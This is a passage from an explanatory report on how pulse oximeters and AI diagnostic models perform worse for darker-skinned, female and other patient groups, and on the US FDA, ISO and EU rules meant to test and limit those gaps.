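The FDA knew about the problem when it wrote the 2013 guidance. Bickler and two colleagues had reported in 2005 that three leading oximeters read too high on dark skin and called for warnings on the devices. According to KFF Health News, the FDA suggested in a 2007 draft that about 30 percent of test participants should have dark skin. The final 2013 version lowered this to two "darkly pigmented" people or 15 percent of participants, whichever was larger.

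The guidance didn't define "darkly pigmented", so a manufacturer could follow the recommendation in good faith with two people whose skin was only moderately dark. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, which assessed 34 volunteers, observers judging by eye with a common skin color scale often classified people as dark-skinned when an instrument that measures color did not.

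The guidance also didn't ask for a separate result for those two people. Their readings went into the pooled A<sub>rms</sub> with everyone else's, so even a manufacturer that followed every recommendation could get a biased oximeter cleared. Manufacturers were also free to ignore the recommendations, because FDA guidance isn't legally binding.

Kadija Ferryman of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues looked for signs that manufacturers had taken the advice. According to Sleep Review, they collected 767 summaries that manufacturers had published when the FDA cleared their oximeters, and searched them for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color.

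| Years | Summaries | With at least one of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2012 | 412 | 17 (4.1%) |
| 2013–2015 | 87 | 12 (13.8%) |
| 2016–2024 | 268 | 67 (25%) |

The guidance probably had some effect, since the share rose sixfold. But the actual compliance rate could be higher or lower than 25 percent. It could be higher because a manufacturer may have tested people with dark skin without mentioning it in a short public summary. The FDA told its outside advisers before a 2024 meeting that it had required clinical data from participants with different skin pigmentation. The rate could also be lower, since a summary counted if it contained a single relevant word, whether or not the study included enough dark-skinned people. Many of the summaries that counted only described participants' skin as "dark" or "light", or gave their race.

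A hospital choosing an oximeter could not learn from three-quarters of the recent summaries whether anyone had tested the device on darker skin or how well it had performed.

### What the FDA proposed in 2025

The FDA began to reconsider its rules after the 2020 letter by Sjoding and colleagues. It issued a safety warning in 2021 and consulted its advisers in 2022 and 2024. Before the second meeting, it proposed raising the minimum study size from 10 people to 24. Many advisers feared that 24 would still be too few, according to Respiratory Therapy.

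The draft guidance, FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), goes much further. It recommends testing with at least 150 healthy adults and 3,000 pairs of readings, about 20 per person. The readings should be spread over true saturations from 70 to 100 percent, with at least 30 percent in each third of that range.

An observer compares each participant's forehead with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten colors from very light to very dark. The participants form three groups: tones 1 to 4, 5 to 7, and 8 to 10. Each group must include at least a quarter of the participants, and men and women must each make up at least 40 percent of each group.

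Staff also measure the individual typology angle (ITA, lower for darker skin) with an instrument, both on the forehead and where the sensor's light enters the skin. For a fingertip clip, that is just behind the nail. At least half of the darkest group should have a forehead ITA of −50° or lower. The typical dark-skinned patient in EXAKT, the British study of home oximeters, had lighter skin than that, with an ITA of −44° on the back of the hand.

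Other recommendations make it harder for manufacturers, who can run their own tests, to get a flattering result. Nobody whose readings helped set the oximeter's calibration curve should take part, because the curve was fitted to those people. The analysis should also include everyone who enrolled, so a manufacturer can't leave out the people on whom its device did badly.

To pass, an oximeter has to meet three conditions:

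- Its overall A<sub>rms</sub> is below 3 percent.
- Between any two of the MST groups, the differential bias (the difference in average error) is below 3.5 points at true saturations of 70 to 85 percent, and below 1.5 points above 85 percent.
- The differential bias is below the same limits for a 100-degree difference in ITA at the sensor, which is roughly the distance from the lightest possible skin to the darkest.

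The manufacturer has to show each of these with 95 percent confidence, so the whole margin of error must lie below the limit. An oximeter with a measured A<sub>rms</sub> of 2.9 percent passes under the 2013 guidance but would fail under the draft unless its margin of error was smaller than 0.1 points.

### How large a gap could remain

The invented oximeter in the table above would fail the new test if it read 4 points too high on darker skin. A device with a smaller bias could pass and still miss low oxygen much more often in one group. In the earlier example, with an alarm set at 94 percent, a true saturation of 92 and a spread of 2 points, a bias of 1 point raises the miss rate from 16 percent to 31 percent. A manufacturer with a large enough study could show that a 1-point difference is below the limit of 1.5.

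The EXAKT results suggest that this would happen with real devices. The five home oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin over a 90-degree difference in ITA. Over 100 degrees, that would be about 0.7 to 1.7 points, so the worst model would fail the limit for high saturations but some of the others might pass, even though all five had miss-rate gaps of more than 5 points.

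The draft sets no limit on how many cases of low oxygen an oximeter can miss. An oximeter that read 2 points too high on everyone, with a spread of 1.5 points, would have no differential bias and an A<sub>rms</sub> of 2.5 percent. It would pass if the study was large enough, although it would miss many people with low oxygen in every group.

### Labels, and oximeters already on sale

A manufacturer whose oximeter passes could say on the package that the device performs comparably on people with a wide variety of skin tones. The FDA also plans to list these oximeters on its website. For prescription devices, the package insert would give the average error in each of the three MST groups.

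The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, objected that a manufacturer could stay silent about a known failure. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders* that the association wants a warning label on any oximeter that has given biased readings. Anyone who read and understood the figures in the package insert would notice a large difference, but Lipnick and colleagues doubt that clinicians will. They point out that an oximeter with an acceptable A<sub>rms</sub> of 2.3 percent can still make errors that matter to a patient, which few users would guess from the number.

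The draft's sample warning is easier to understand: a reading of 90 percent may mean a true saturation of 87 to 93 percent, and a reading of 80 percent may mean 75 to 85 percent.

Manufacturers could keep selling oximeters already on the market without new tests. The FDA recommends that they collect data on skin tone, from a laboratory study or hospital records, and submit it in a new 510(k) application. To encourage this, it intends to review such applications within 30 days if the device hasn't changed significantly. A company whose oximeter would probably fail has little reason to apply.

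### The new international standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a separate standard for oximeters, which manufacturers use in many countries. The new edition, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), came out in April. The 2017 edition allowed an A<sub>rms</sub> of up to 4 percent. The main changes, listed in the new edition's foreword, require manufacturers to meet a lower limit, test more people with a more even range of skin pigmentation, determine the differential bias, and disclose more of their results.

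| | FDA guidance, 2013 | FDA draft, 2025 | ISO standard, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | At least 10 | At least 150 | More than in 2017 |
| Darker-skinned participants | Two people or 15%, whichever is more | At least 25% in the darkest of three groups | Equal contributions across the range of pigmentation |
| A<sub>rms</sub> | Up to 3% for most sensors | Below 3%, including the margin of error | Lower limit than in 2017 |
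| Differential bias | No test | Below 3.5 points at low saturation and 1.5 points above 85% | Manufacturer must determine it |
| Status | Current, nonbinding | Unfinished, nonbinding | Published, voluntary |

The standard also explicitly requires manufacturers to include accessories, such as the finger sensor, when they test accuracy. This matters because dark skin raised the readings more with adhesive sensors than with clip-on ones in the 2007 laboratory study.

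ISO standards are voluntary, but they influence regulators. ISO wrote this one partly to address the European Union's safety requirements for medical devices, and the FDA's draft relies on the 2017 edition for its test method. ISO withdrew that edition on April 10, 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia. The FDA will therefore have to update the draft before finishing it, and could then adopt more of the ISO standard.

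Al-Faruque reports that two industry groups, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), asked the FDA in March 2025 to follow the coming ISO edition, as did the oximeter maker Medtronic. One large difference between the FDA and ISO recommendations was the number of participants. ISO recommended 24, according to MDMA.

### A test of 34 oximeters

In *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025), published in *Anesthesia & Analgesia* in April 2026, Hughes, Chen and colleagues at UCSF tested 34 common oximeters on healthy volunteers at saturations from 70 to 100 percent. They judged the results against both the old rules and the expected ones. They designed the study before the FDA and ISO had finished their proposals, so they used the criteria the two had shared by then.

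| Criteria | Oximeters that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| ISO standard of 2017 (A<sub>rms</sub> up to 4%) | 28 |
| FDA guidance of 2013 (A<sub>rms</sub> up to 3%) | 22 |
| Expected ISO standard (A<sub>rms</sub> and differential bias) | 21 |
| Expected FDA criteria | 1 |

Twelve of the 34 oximeters failed even the old accuracy limit, which the FDA has recommended since 2013. In the earlier study of 11 fingertip oximeters, five failed the same limit, and some performed worse than their manufacturers claimed. Weak rules therefore explain only part of the problem, because some devices on sale don't meet them. A higher price doesn't guarantee better performance. According to KFF Health News, the UCSF laboratory has found some $35 oximeters that work better than others costing $350.

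Only one oximeter passed under the expected FDA criteria, mostly because the study was small. This result is from groups of 24 people, far fewer than the 150 in the draft, and more oximeters passed when the researchers used larger groups.

A rough calculation shows why size matters so much. Suppose an oximeter's average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the three skin tone groups are equally large. For two groups of *k* people each, the margin of error on the difference between them is about

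margin = ±1.96 × 1.2 × √(2 / *k*).

With 24 participants, *k* is 8 and the margin is 1.2 points, so the oximeter can pass the 1.5-point limit only if the measured difference is below 0.3 points. With 150 participants, *k* is 50 and the margin is 0.5 points, so it can pass with a measured difference of up to 1.0 points. A fair oximeter can easily fail the smaller test because the manufacturer hasn't collected enough evidence to show that it is fair.

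Under the 2013 guidance, a biased oximeter is more likely to be cleared if its study is small, because a small study is unlikely to detect the bias. The draft instead requires the manufacturer to show that any bias is small, so a larger study improves the chances of clearance for an oximeter with little bias.

When a study is small, luck can also decide whether an oximeter passes. Hughes and colleagues used a computer simulation to vary which volunteers' results counted, and found that 18 of the 34 oximeters could pass or fail depending on the choice. A manufacturer whose oximeter failed could test another 24 people and might well get a pass.

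Eleven of the 34 oximeters read higher on people with dark fingers than on people with light ones. Hughes and colleagues conclude that only some oximeters have this bias. That may be true, but groups of about 24 people are too small to rule out a difference of about half a point in the others. The much larger EXAKT study found that all five models it tested read higher on darker skin.

### The case for 150 people, and the case against

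AdvaMed and MDMA called the 150-person figure arbitrary. MDMA argued that the FDA had derived it from one oximeter with borderline performance, and that it may be more than is statistically necessary. Both groups also warned that testing laboratories couldn't handle such large studies for the whole US market, which could cause shortages, especially of oximeters for newborns.

Lipnick and colleagues share some of these worries, although they consider the draft a significant improvement. They list four ways in which such large studies could backfire:

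- The market could shrink, because perhaps only one or two manufacturers could carry out such studies soon.
- Large manufacturers might test only their new models, so hospitals would have to buy expensive replacements for oximeters that they already own.
- Buyers might wrongly assume that the newly cleared oximeters are better and worth a higher price.
- Higher prices, slower innovation or fewer available devices could harm patients.

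Some evidence supports the concern about testing capacity. In March 2025 the dermatologist Jenna Lester told MedTech Dive that only two US laboratories did this kind of testing. Medtronic has had its own research laboratory in Denver since 2023, but a small competitor could hardly afford one. Nobody has shown how much the studies would raise prices. KFF Health News put annual oximeter sales at about $3 billion, so a large company could spread the cost over many devices.

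Access matters most in poor countries, where a clinic that can't get a cheap oximeter may have none at all. Without one, a nurse has to look for a blue tinge in the skin, which is far less reliable. But the FDA's rules apply to devices for the US market, and clinics elsewhere can buy oximeters that the agency has never cleared. The rules would harm those clinics if manufacturers stopped making affordable models because they could no longer sell them in the United States.

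The UCSF test is the strongest evidence for a large study. If more than half of the oximeters can pass or fail depending on which 24 people take part, the number of participants that industry prefers is too small for a reliable answer. But 150 isn't necessarily the right number for every device. An oximeter with little scatter and no difference between groups could demonstrate this with fewer people, while a borderline one might need more.

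Lipnick and colleagues therefore recommend an adaptive study, in which a manufacturer starts with a smaller group and adds people until the result is clear. The draft already allows this when feasible, but it doesn't set a minimum starting number. Setting one would answer much of the industry's objection without going back to 24 people.

### Other weaknesses in the draft

Acting on some of the commentary's criticisms would make the rules stricter. Under the draft, a quarter of participants must be in the darkest MST group, and only half of that group needs to have skin that the instrument measures as very dark. So as few as 12.5 percent of participants could have skin that is dark by objective measurement. Lipnick and colleagues want ITA cutoffs for light, medium and dark skin, because an observer with a color chart can be biased, consciously or not.

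That would be a useful fix, but the percentage makes the weakness look worse than it is. In a study of 150 people, 12.5 percent is about 19 people. The 2013 guidance asked for 15 percent or two people, and let the manufacturer decide who counted as dark-skinned.

A more serious gap is that the draft doesn't stop manufacturers from warming volunteers' hands to strengthen the pulse signal, although they should report how strong the signal was. The draft also doesn't require tests on patients. Hugh Cassiere, who chaired the FDA's advisory panel, warned in 2024 that new rules could produce oximeters that work in healthy dark-skinned adults but "not fix the problem".

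Patient studies are hard because few patients in well-equipped hospitals have low saturation that stays stable long enough to measure. Lipnick and colleagues suggest bringing the laboratory test closer to hospital conditions, for instance by leaving volunteers' hands cold. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, asked the FDA for reviews of oximeters after they go on sale, MedTech Dive reports.

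The limits on differential bias also need more work. According to Lipnick and colleagues, the FDA based them largely on preliminary data from one or two oximeters. Data from the 34 oximeters in the UCSF study could help the agency set better limits, particularly if it worked out how many cases of low oxygen an oximeter could miss while still meeting each limit.

### While the draft is unfinished

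Researchers feared from the start that the FDA would never finish the guidance. President Trump took office two weeks after its publication and ordered federal agencies to end their diversity programs. The FDA didn't respond when MedTech Dive asked whether the order applied to the oximeter guidance.

The FDA still plans to finish the oximeter guidance. On October 1, 2026, it put the guidance on the second of its two priority lists for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) explains that the agency will work on the documents on that list if it has the resources. Nearly two years after the draft, manufacturers can still follow the 2013 guidance.

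Meanwhile, some new oximeters come with claims about skin tone. Philips received clearance in July 2026 for a reusable finger clip with an A<sub>rms</sub> of 1.6 percent "across diverse skin tones", according to Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*. That is well below the limit of 3 percent, but it combines the readings of all participants. If a quarter of them had dark skin and readings within each group had a spread of 1.3 points, the clip could read 1.9 points too high on people with dark skin, be correct on average for everyone else, and still have an A<sub>rms</sub> of 1.6. Philips could show whether the clip has such a bias by publishing the average error for each group.

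Medtronic announced clearance of Nell-EQ, a new processor for its Nellcor oximeters that it designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Hospitals would need the differential bias to judge whether it succeeded. In October 2026, Masimo (2026) announced clearance of another new oximetry technology, smartSET.

No version of the guidance covers every oximeter that people buy. The draft excludes devices sold for general wellness, sport or aviation, which the FDA doesn't review before they go on sale. Many people can't tell these devices from medical oximeters, and may use one to decide whether to go to a hospital. AdvaMed warned that strict tests for home medical oximeters could make this problem worse, because manufacturers could avoid the tests by selling their oximeters as wellness products.

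Better labels would help with that. AdvaMed and MDMA want wellness oximeters clearly labeled as not for medical use. Lipnick and colleagues propose marking cleared oximeters instead, with the date of clearance and a code that links to the test results on an FDA website. This has the advantage of not relying on the sellers of unreviewed devices to label them.

A wellness sensor can also become part of a medical product, for example when software uses its readings to warn someone about possible sleep apnea. The FDA notes in its draft that the recommendations may be useful in reviewing such software. Sensor errors on darker skin could carry over into the software's warnings.

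Some changes have come from outside the FDA. Roots Community Health, a clinic in Oakland, California, sued several oximeter manufacturers in 2023. In a settlement, Medtronic agreed to give its California hospital customers labels and brochures about possible errors on dark skin, and three makers of home oximeters added warnings. A 2022 Connecticut law bans insurers from denying home oxygen or other services solely because of an oximeter reading, so a patient whose oximeter reads too high can still qualify on other evidence, such as a blood test.

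## Do AI medical devices miss disease more often in some groups?

AI models trained on medical images and records have missed disease more often in some groups of patients, and the gaps are still large in newer models. A gap that retraining narrows at one hospital can widen at another, so one test before sale isn't enough. The FDA has begun to ask manufacturers for results by group, but for most AI devices its advice isn't binding.

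Unlike an oximeter, most medical AI learns from records doctors made during ordinary care, so it can learn the doctors' habits along with the signs of disease.

### Sick patients labeled healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on 707,626 chest X-rays from three public collections. The models checked each X-ray for a list of diseases and could also label it "no finding". The researchers measured the miss rate, which is how often a model gave that label to a patient who had a disease.

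The largest collection, MIMIC-CXR, includes race and type of insurance for many patients. The model trained on it missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. People under 20 make up only 2 percent of the images and Hispanic patients 6 percent, but women make up 48 percent, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The miss rate was often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups. For instance, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women.

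The groups with more misses had fewer false alarms, which means the model erred toward labeling these patients healthy. If their X-rays were just harder to read, both kinds of error should be more common. Oximeters also err toward healthy readings for patients with darker skin.

Part of the difference in miss rates between groups may come from how common the disease is in each group. In an invented example, a model checks 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients for disease.

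| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease | 600 | 200 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 30% |
| False alarm rate | 30% | 15% |
| Sick patients labeled "no finding" | 120 | 60 |
| Healthy patients labeled "no finding" | 280 | 680 |
| Chance that "no finding" is wrong | 30% | 8% |

The model misses a larger share of sick younger patients, yet its "no finding" label is more reliable for younger people because few of them are sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same reversal in their data, for younger people and for women. They still treat the miss rate as the main concern because, if a hospital used such a model to decide whom to see first, the patients it missed would wait longer. That is the right priority for a system meant to catch disease, but a miss-rate gap alone doesn't prove that a model reads one group's X-rays less well.

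Using a separate threshold for each group could even out the errors between groups, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see practical problems. Two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three types of insurance make 180 combinations, many with too few patients to set a threshold reliably. Some people also don't fit into a single racial category.

The study's labels are another weakness. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether the software worked equally well for every group. If radiologists missed disease more often in Black patients, the labels mark the missed cases as healthy, and a model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. Oximeter studies avoid this problem by comparing readings with blood samples.

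The pattern also didn't hold in the collection from the National Institutes of Health, where the model missed disease most often in men and people over 80. The researchers suggest that small numbers may partly explain this. The hospital is also unusual because it admits only patients with illnesses its institutes are studying.

The problem persists in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a vision-language model, which learns from both images and text. On MIMIC-CXR, the model's miss rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Groups with more misses again had fewer false alarms.

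Leaving race and sex out of a model's inputs doesn't prevent such gaps. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026), a review, notes that models can pick up demographic information from the images themselves.

### Skin cancer on darker skin

Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, collected 656 photographs of skin conditions, with a laboratory diagnosis for each. They included about as many images of the darkest skin types (V and VI on the Fitzpatrick scale) as of the lightest (I and II). Two of the models they tested missed these shares of the cancers:

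| Model | Skin types I–II (49 cancers) | Skin types V–VI (48 cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 59% | 88% |
| DeepDerm | 31% | 77% |

With so few cancers, each figure could be off by 9 to 14 points, but the gaps of 29 and 46 points are too large to be due to chance. Unlike the X-ray labels, these diagnoses didn't depend on a doctor's judgment of the same picture.

*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), a review of skin-imaging methods, reports that further training on the varied images narrowed the gap. This suggests that the gap arose partly because the original training data lacked such images. Demographic balance alone isn't enough, according to the review, because the mix of diseases and the type of camera also affect the results.

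*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), a later analysis, found a smaller gap. It pooled studies that reported the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen harmless spot. The AUROC was 0.07 lower on darker skin, so a model that ranked 90 percent of such pairs correctly on lighter skin would rank about 83 percent correctly on darker skin.

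The models performed best in specialist clinics and worst on smartphone pictures. People who use a phone because they can't easily see a dermatologist therefore get the least reliable answers, and the gap for darker skin may add to this problem.

### How a gap can return at another hospital

In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, built a model that gave up to 48 hours' warning of acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function. DeepMind trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients of the US Veterans Health Administration, 94 percent of them men. The other 6 percent would still be about 42,000 women, more patients than many medical datasets have in total.

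Cao and colleagues (2022) rebuilt parts of an AI model that predicts acute kidney injury and tested it on 278,813 stays at 118 VA hospitals and 165,359 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model performed worse for women in both health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*.

The researchers then tried to reduce the difference in the model's performance between men and women. The rebuilt model combined 160 decision trees, each a series of simple questions about a patient's records. They added ten trees trained on Michigan patients, who were more evenly split between men and women. The extended model performed better overall at Michigan and the difference between the sexes shrank there, but it grew at the VA.

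Cao and colleagues next compared women with similar characteristics in the two health systems, and the model's performance still differed. They concluded that neither the women's characteristics nor their small number explained the worse results at the VA. The likelier cause was that the VA's doctors treated men and women differently.

A model can miss disease more often in one group because doctors test that group less often. Suppose a model flags anyone with a high result on a certain blood test, and everyone who is developing kidney injury would have a high result if tested. At hospital A, doctors order the test for 80 percent of these patients, men and women alike, so the model misses 20 percent of each. At hospital B, they order it for 80 percent of the men but only 50 percent of the women, so the model misses half the women, although the software and the disease are the same. Evaluating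 the model only at hospital A would not reveal this gap, however many patients were included.

Patients differ between hospitals too. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested another kidney-injury model in six health systems. They found that performance was likely to fall at a new site, and traced this to differences in risk factors between populations. Skin models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar images. In a 2019 competition described in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the best model's average accuracy across diagnoses fell from 82.0 percent on familiar kinds of images to 58.8 percent on images meant to reflect the variety in clinics.

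Results by group from the manufacturer's study sites are therefore only a first check. Hospitals also need to know how the device performs on their own patients, and whether an update has changed that performance.

### A skin cancer device approved with a condition

In January 2024 the FDA authorized DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps family doctors decide whether to send a patient to a dermatologist. It shines pulses of light on a suspicious spot and measures what scatters back at 47 wavelengths. Its software then displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further".

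Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. Of the 700 training cases with a recorded skin type, 57 were types IV to VI, and only three were type VI, the darkest. In the main trial, doctors biopsied all 1,579 suspicious spots on 1,005 patients. The device missed 4.5 percent of the cancers and high-risk moles but flagged 79 percent of the harmless spots.

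The results for melanoma, the most dangerous of the three cancers it looks for, were weaker. These figures include severely atypical moles.

| Skin type | Patients in the trial | Melanomas | Missed by the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–III | 729 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| IV | 148 | 5 | 1 |
| V | 110 | 6 | 1 |
| VI | 18 | 1 | 0 |

The device missed 2 of 12 melanomas, or 17 percent, in skin types IV to VI combined. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 48 percent. The doctors on their own missed 4 of the same 12. The FDA took this as a sign that the device was safe enough for these patients, though the difference was only two melanomas.

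The trial also included fewer people with dark skin than the table suggests. The Fitzpatrick scale measures sensitivity to the sun, not race, and many people with type IV or V skin consider themselves white. Only 29 patients in the whole trial gave a race other than white, seven of them Black, so at least 247 of the 276 patients with types IV to VI were white. DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025) advertises similar accuracy across all Fitzpatrick types, but that is weak evidence of the device's accuracy for Black patients.

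A device can also mislead the doctor who uses it. In a second study, family doctors judged pictures of spots before and after learning the device's result. After they learned it, the share of melanomas they would refer rose from 69 to 75 percent overall but fell from 73 to 58 percent for type IV skin. The drop is based on only two melanomas, so it may be due to chance. A larger study should check it, because a wrong "Monitor" result can lead a doctor to dismiss a correct suspicion.

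The Hospitalist reported that the FDA authorized the device on condition that the company test it further after it went on the market, including in groups with few melanomas in the earlier studies. To narrow the margin of error to 10 percentage points either way, the new study would need about 50 melanomas in patients with skin types IV to VI. The trial found 12 melanomas among 276 such patients. At that rate, the company would need about 1,150 patients with these skin types, and many more to learn anything about type VI.

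Almost two years later, the condition had not visibly changed what the company told doctors. In its November 2025 compendium, the company still warned that it had less data on melanoma in skin types IV to VI and advised doctors to rely mainly on their own concern when referring these patients. That advice is sensible, but it means the device gives the least help to the patients for whom there is the least evidence. The company lists a study on skin of color among the compendium's key studies, but doesn't identify any of those studies as the testing that the FDA required.

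The FDA's outside advisers had foreseen this problem. At a 2022 meeting, they unanimously agreed that studies should include all skin types. They were willing to let a company fill gaps in its studies after its device went on sale, but worried that it would then lose the motivation to collect data from darker-skinned patients, according to the FDA's record of the meeting.

### Binding rules for similar devices

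The FDA has since required manufacturers of similar devices that dermatologists use to test them on patients of different ages and skin types and analyze the results separately for each group. The rules, in the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), took effect in April. The label must give the device's performance for each relevant group, describe the patients whose data trained the software, and name any group for whom the device may not work as expected. Manufacturers must also collect data after the device goes on sale unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence is enough.

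This is stricter than the FDA's nonbinding advice on oximeters. But the same order moved these devices from the agency's strictest review to the easier 510(k) route. Most of the 2022 advisers had thought more evidence was needed first. The FDA answered that data on existing devices, combined with the new requirements, were enough.

The order also normally requires a device to detect at least 90 percent of the lesions most likely to spread, but it sets no minimum for each group. If 5 percent of the melanomas were on darker skin, a device could detect only 60 percent of those and 92 percent of the rest, and still reach 90.4 percent overall. The separate results on the label would show the gap, but the order does not limit it.

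### What the FDA asks of other AI devices

The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, most through 510(k) clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Few have requirements as specific as those for skin cancer devices.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in general. It recommends that manufacturers use data that represent the intended patients, report results for relevant subgroups, and plan how to monitor the device after sale. It also covers drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as patients or medical practice change. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device center, told a conference that manufacturers must train their software on data that reflect the intended patients and should also test it on those patients.

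Taylor reports that in October 2026 the FDA put this guidance on its top-priority list for fiscal 2027, one level above the oximeter guidance. The guidance will still be advisory once it is final.

Since 2022, US law has let a manufacturer get approval in advance for a plan of future changes to a device and then make them without a new application. This can help patients by speeding up a fix for a group that a model serves badly. But the ten trees added to the kidney model were meant to be such a fix, and they widened the gap at the VA. An update plan should therefore require new results by group at several hospitals before each release.

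Outsiders can rarely check how a cleared device performs in different groups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public summaries for 692 devices authorized from 1995 to 2023. Only 3.6 percent of the summaries, about 25, reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied, so at most about 25 could have given results by race. Participants' ages were missing from 81.6 percent. As with oximeters, some manufacturers may have tested their devices in different groups without publishing the results.

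Some medical software falls outside these rules. In early 2026 the FDA exempted certain wellness features and tools that support doctors' decisions from device regulation, according to MedTech Dive.

### Generative AI

By June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from fixed answers. On August 18 it published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy.

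In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions in the FDA's discussion paper. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, one idea is to assess a device's competence somewhat like a clinician's, first with benchmark tests and then by confirming it in clinical use. Testing generative AI devices by group would be harder than testing DermaSensor, which gives one of two answers. A chatbot might give two patients equally accurate answers but urge only one of them to see a doctor.

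The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before devices are sold and rely more on monitoring afterward, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This could bring useful devices to patients sooner, and some problems appear only in real use. But DermaSensor shows the risk of leaving the evidence on small groups until later. Because missed cases are rarely recorded, monitoring would have to include further tests on a sample of the patients the software classified as healthy.

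### The European Union's requirements

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets legal requirements for the data used to train and test high-risk AI, including AI medical devices that need an outside review before sale under the EU's device rules. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could affect people's health or safety, and take steps to prevent them.

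The Act requires the data to take into account the setting in which people will use the system, including its geography. The developer of a model like the kidney model, trained on records from one country's veterans' hospitals, would have to consider whether those records suit a maternity clinic elsewhere. However, the Act sets no maximum gap between groups, and it leaves the developer and the reviewer much room to decide what counts as "sufficiently representative."

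Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could give manufacturers until August 2028. A month later it proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through the device rules, so the Act's data requirements would no longer apply directly to these devices.

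## How should a safety system be tested group by group?

Testers should choose the groups in advance, include enough people from each group who are actually in danger, and require every group's miss rate to be acceptably low even at the upper end of its margin of error. A test with too few children or dark-skinned patients will often find no significant difference even when the system protects them less reliably.

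### Which groups to compare

Testers can group people by something that affects the sensor, such as skin color, height, posture or wheelchair use. They can also use categories that discrimination law protects, such as race, sex, age and disability. Either grouping can hide the fact that the system recognizes some people less reliably than others.

Suppose a detector finds people who are 90 pixels tall in the image more reliably than people who are 60 pixels tall, but age makes no difference at either height. Comparing children with adults of the same pixel height would show no gap. Children would still get less protection, because more of them are only 60 pixels tall.

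A comparison by age would reveal that gap, and comparing legal categories can also reveal causes unrelated to a sensor. The kidney-injury model in the veterans' hospitals performed worse for women, probably because doctors there treated men and women differently. But a legal category can obscure a sensor's effect, as race does when testers use it in place of skin color. Testers therefore need legal categories to find out who is missed more often and measurements to help explain why.

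A test that examines the wrong characteristic can show no problem when one exists. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) created simulated patient records in which they knew the cause of every gap. Their diagnostic tool identified the cause in all 144 controlled cases. When they had it examine the wrong patient characteristics, it identified the cause in none of 48 cases, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

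### Skin color by eye and by instrument

The share of people who count as dark-skinned depends heavily on the method used to classify them. In *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2025) assessed the skin pigment of 789 adults in San Francisco in several ways.

| Definition of dark skin | Share of participants |
|---|---|
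| Fitzpatrick types V–VI, judged by eye | 26% |
| Participant identifies as Black or African American | 23% |
| Monk Skin Tone (MST) 8–10, judged by eye | 16% |
| Individual typology angle (ITA) below −30° | 14% |
| ITA below −50° | 7% |

If a manufacturer had to recruit a quarter of its volunteers from people with dark skin, it could meet the quota with this group by using the Fitzpatrick scale, even though only 7 percent had very dark skin by measurement. The measured share also depends on the part of the body. With a cutoff of −30°, 16.4 percent of participants had dark skin on the back of the fingertip, but only 5.1 percent did on the inner upper arm and 0.7 percent on the pad of the finger.

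Wrong labels make a gap look smaller. Suppose an oximeter misses 40 percent of low-oxygen cases in people with an ITA below −30° and 16 percent in everyone else, a gap of 24 points. In the study by Lipnick and colleagues, 77 percent of the people in MST 8–10 had an ITA that low, compared with 51 percent of those in Fitzpatrick V–VI. The miss rates for the two "dark" groups would be

MST 8–10: 0.77 × 40% + 0.23 × 16% = 34.5%

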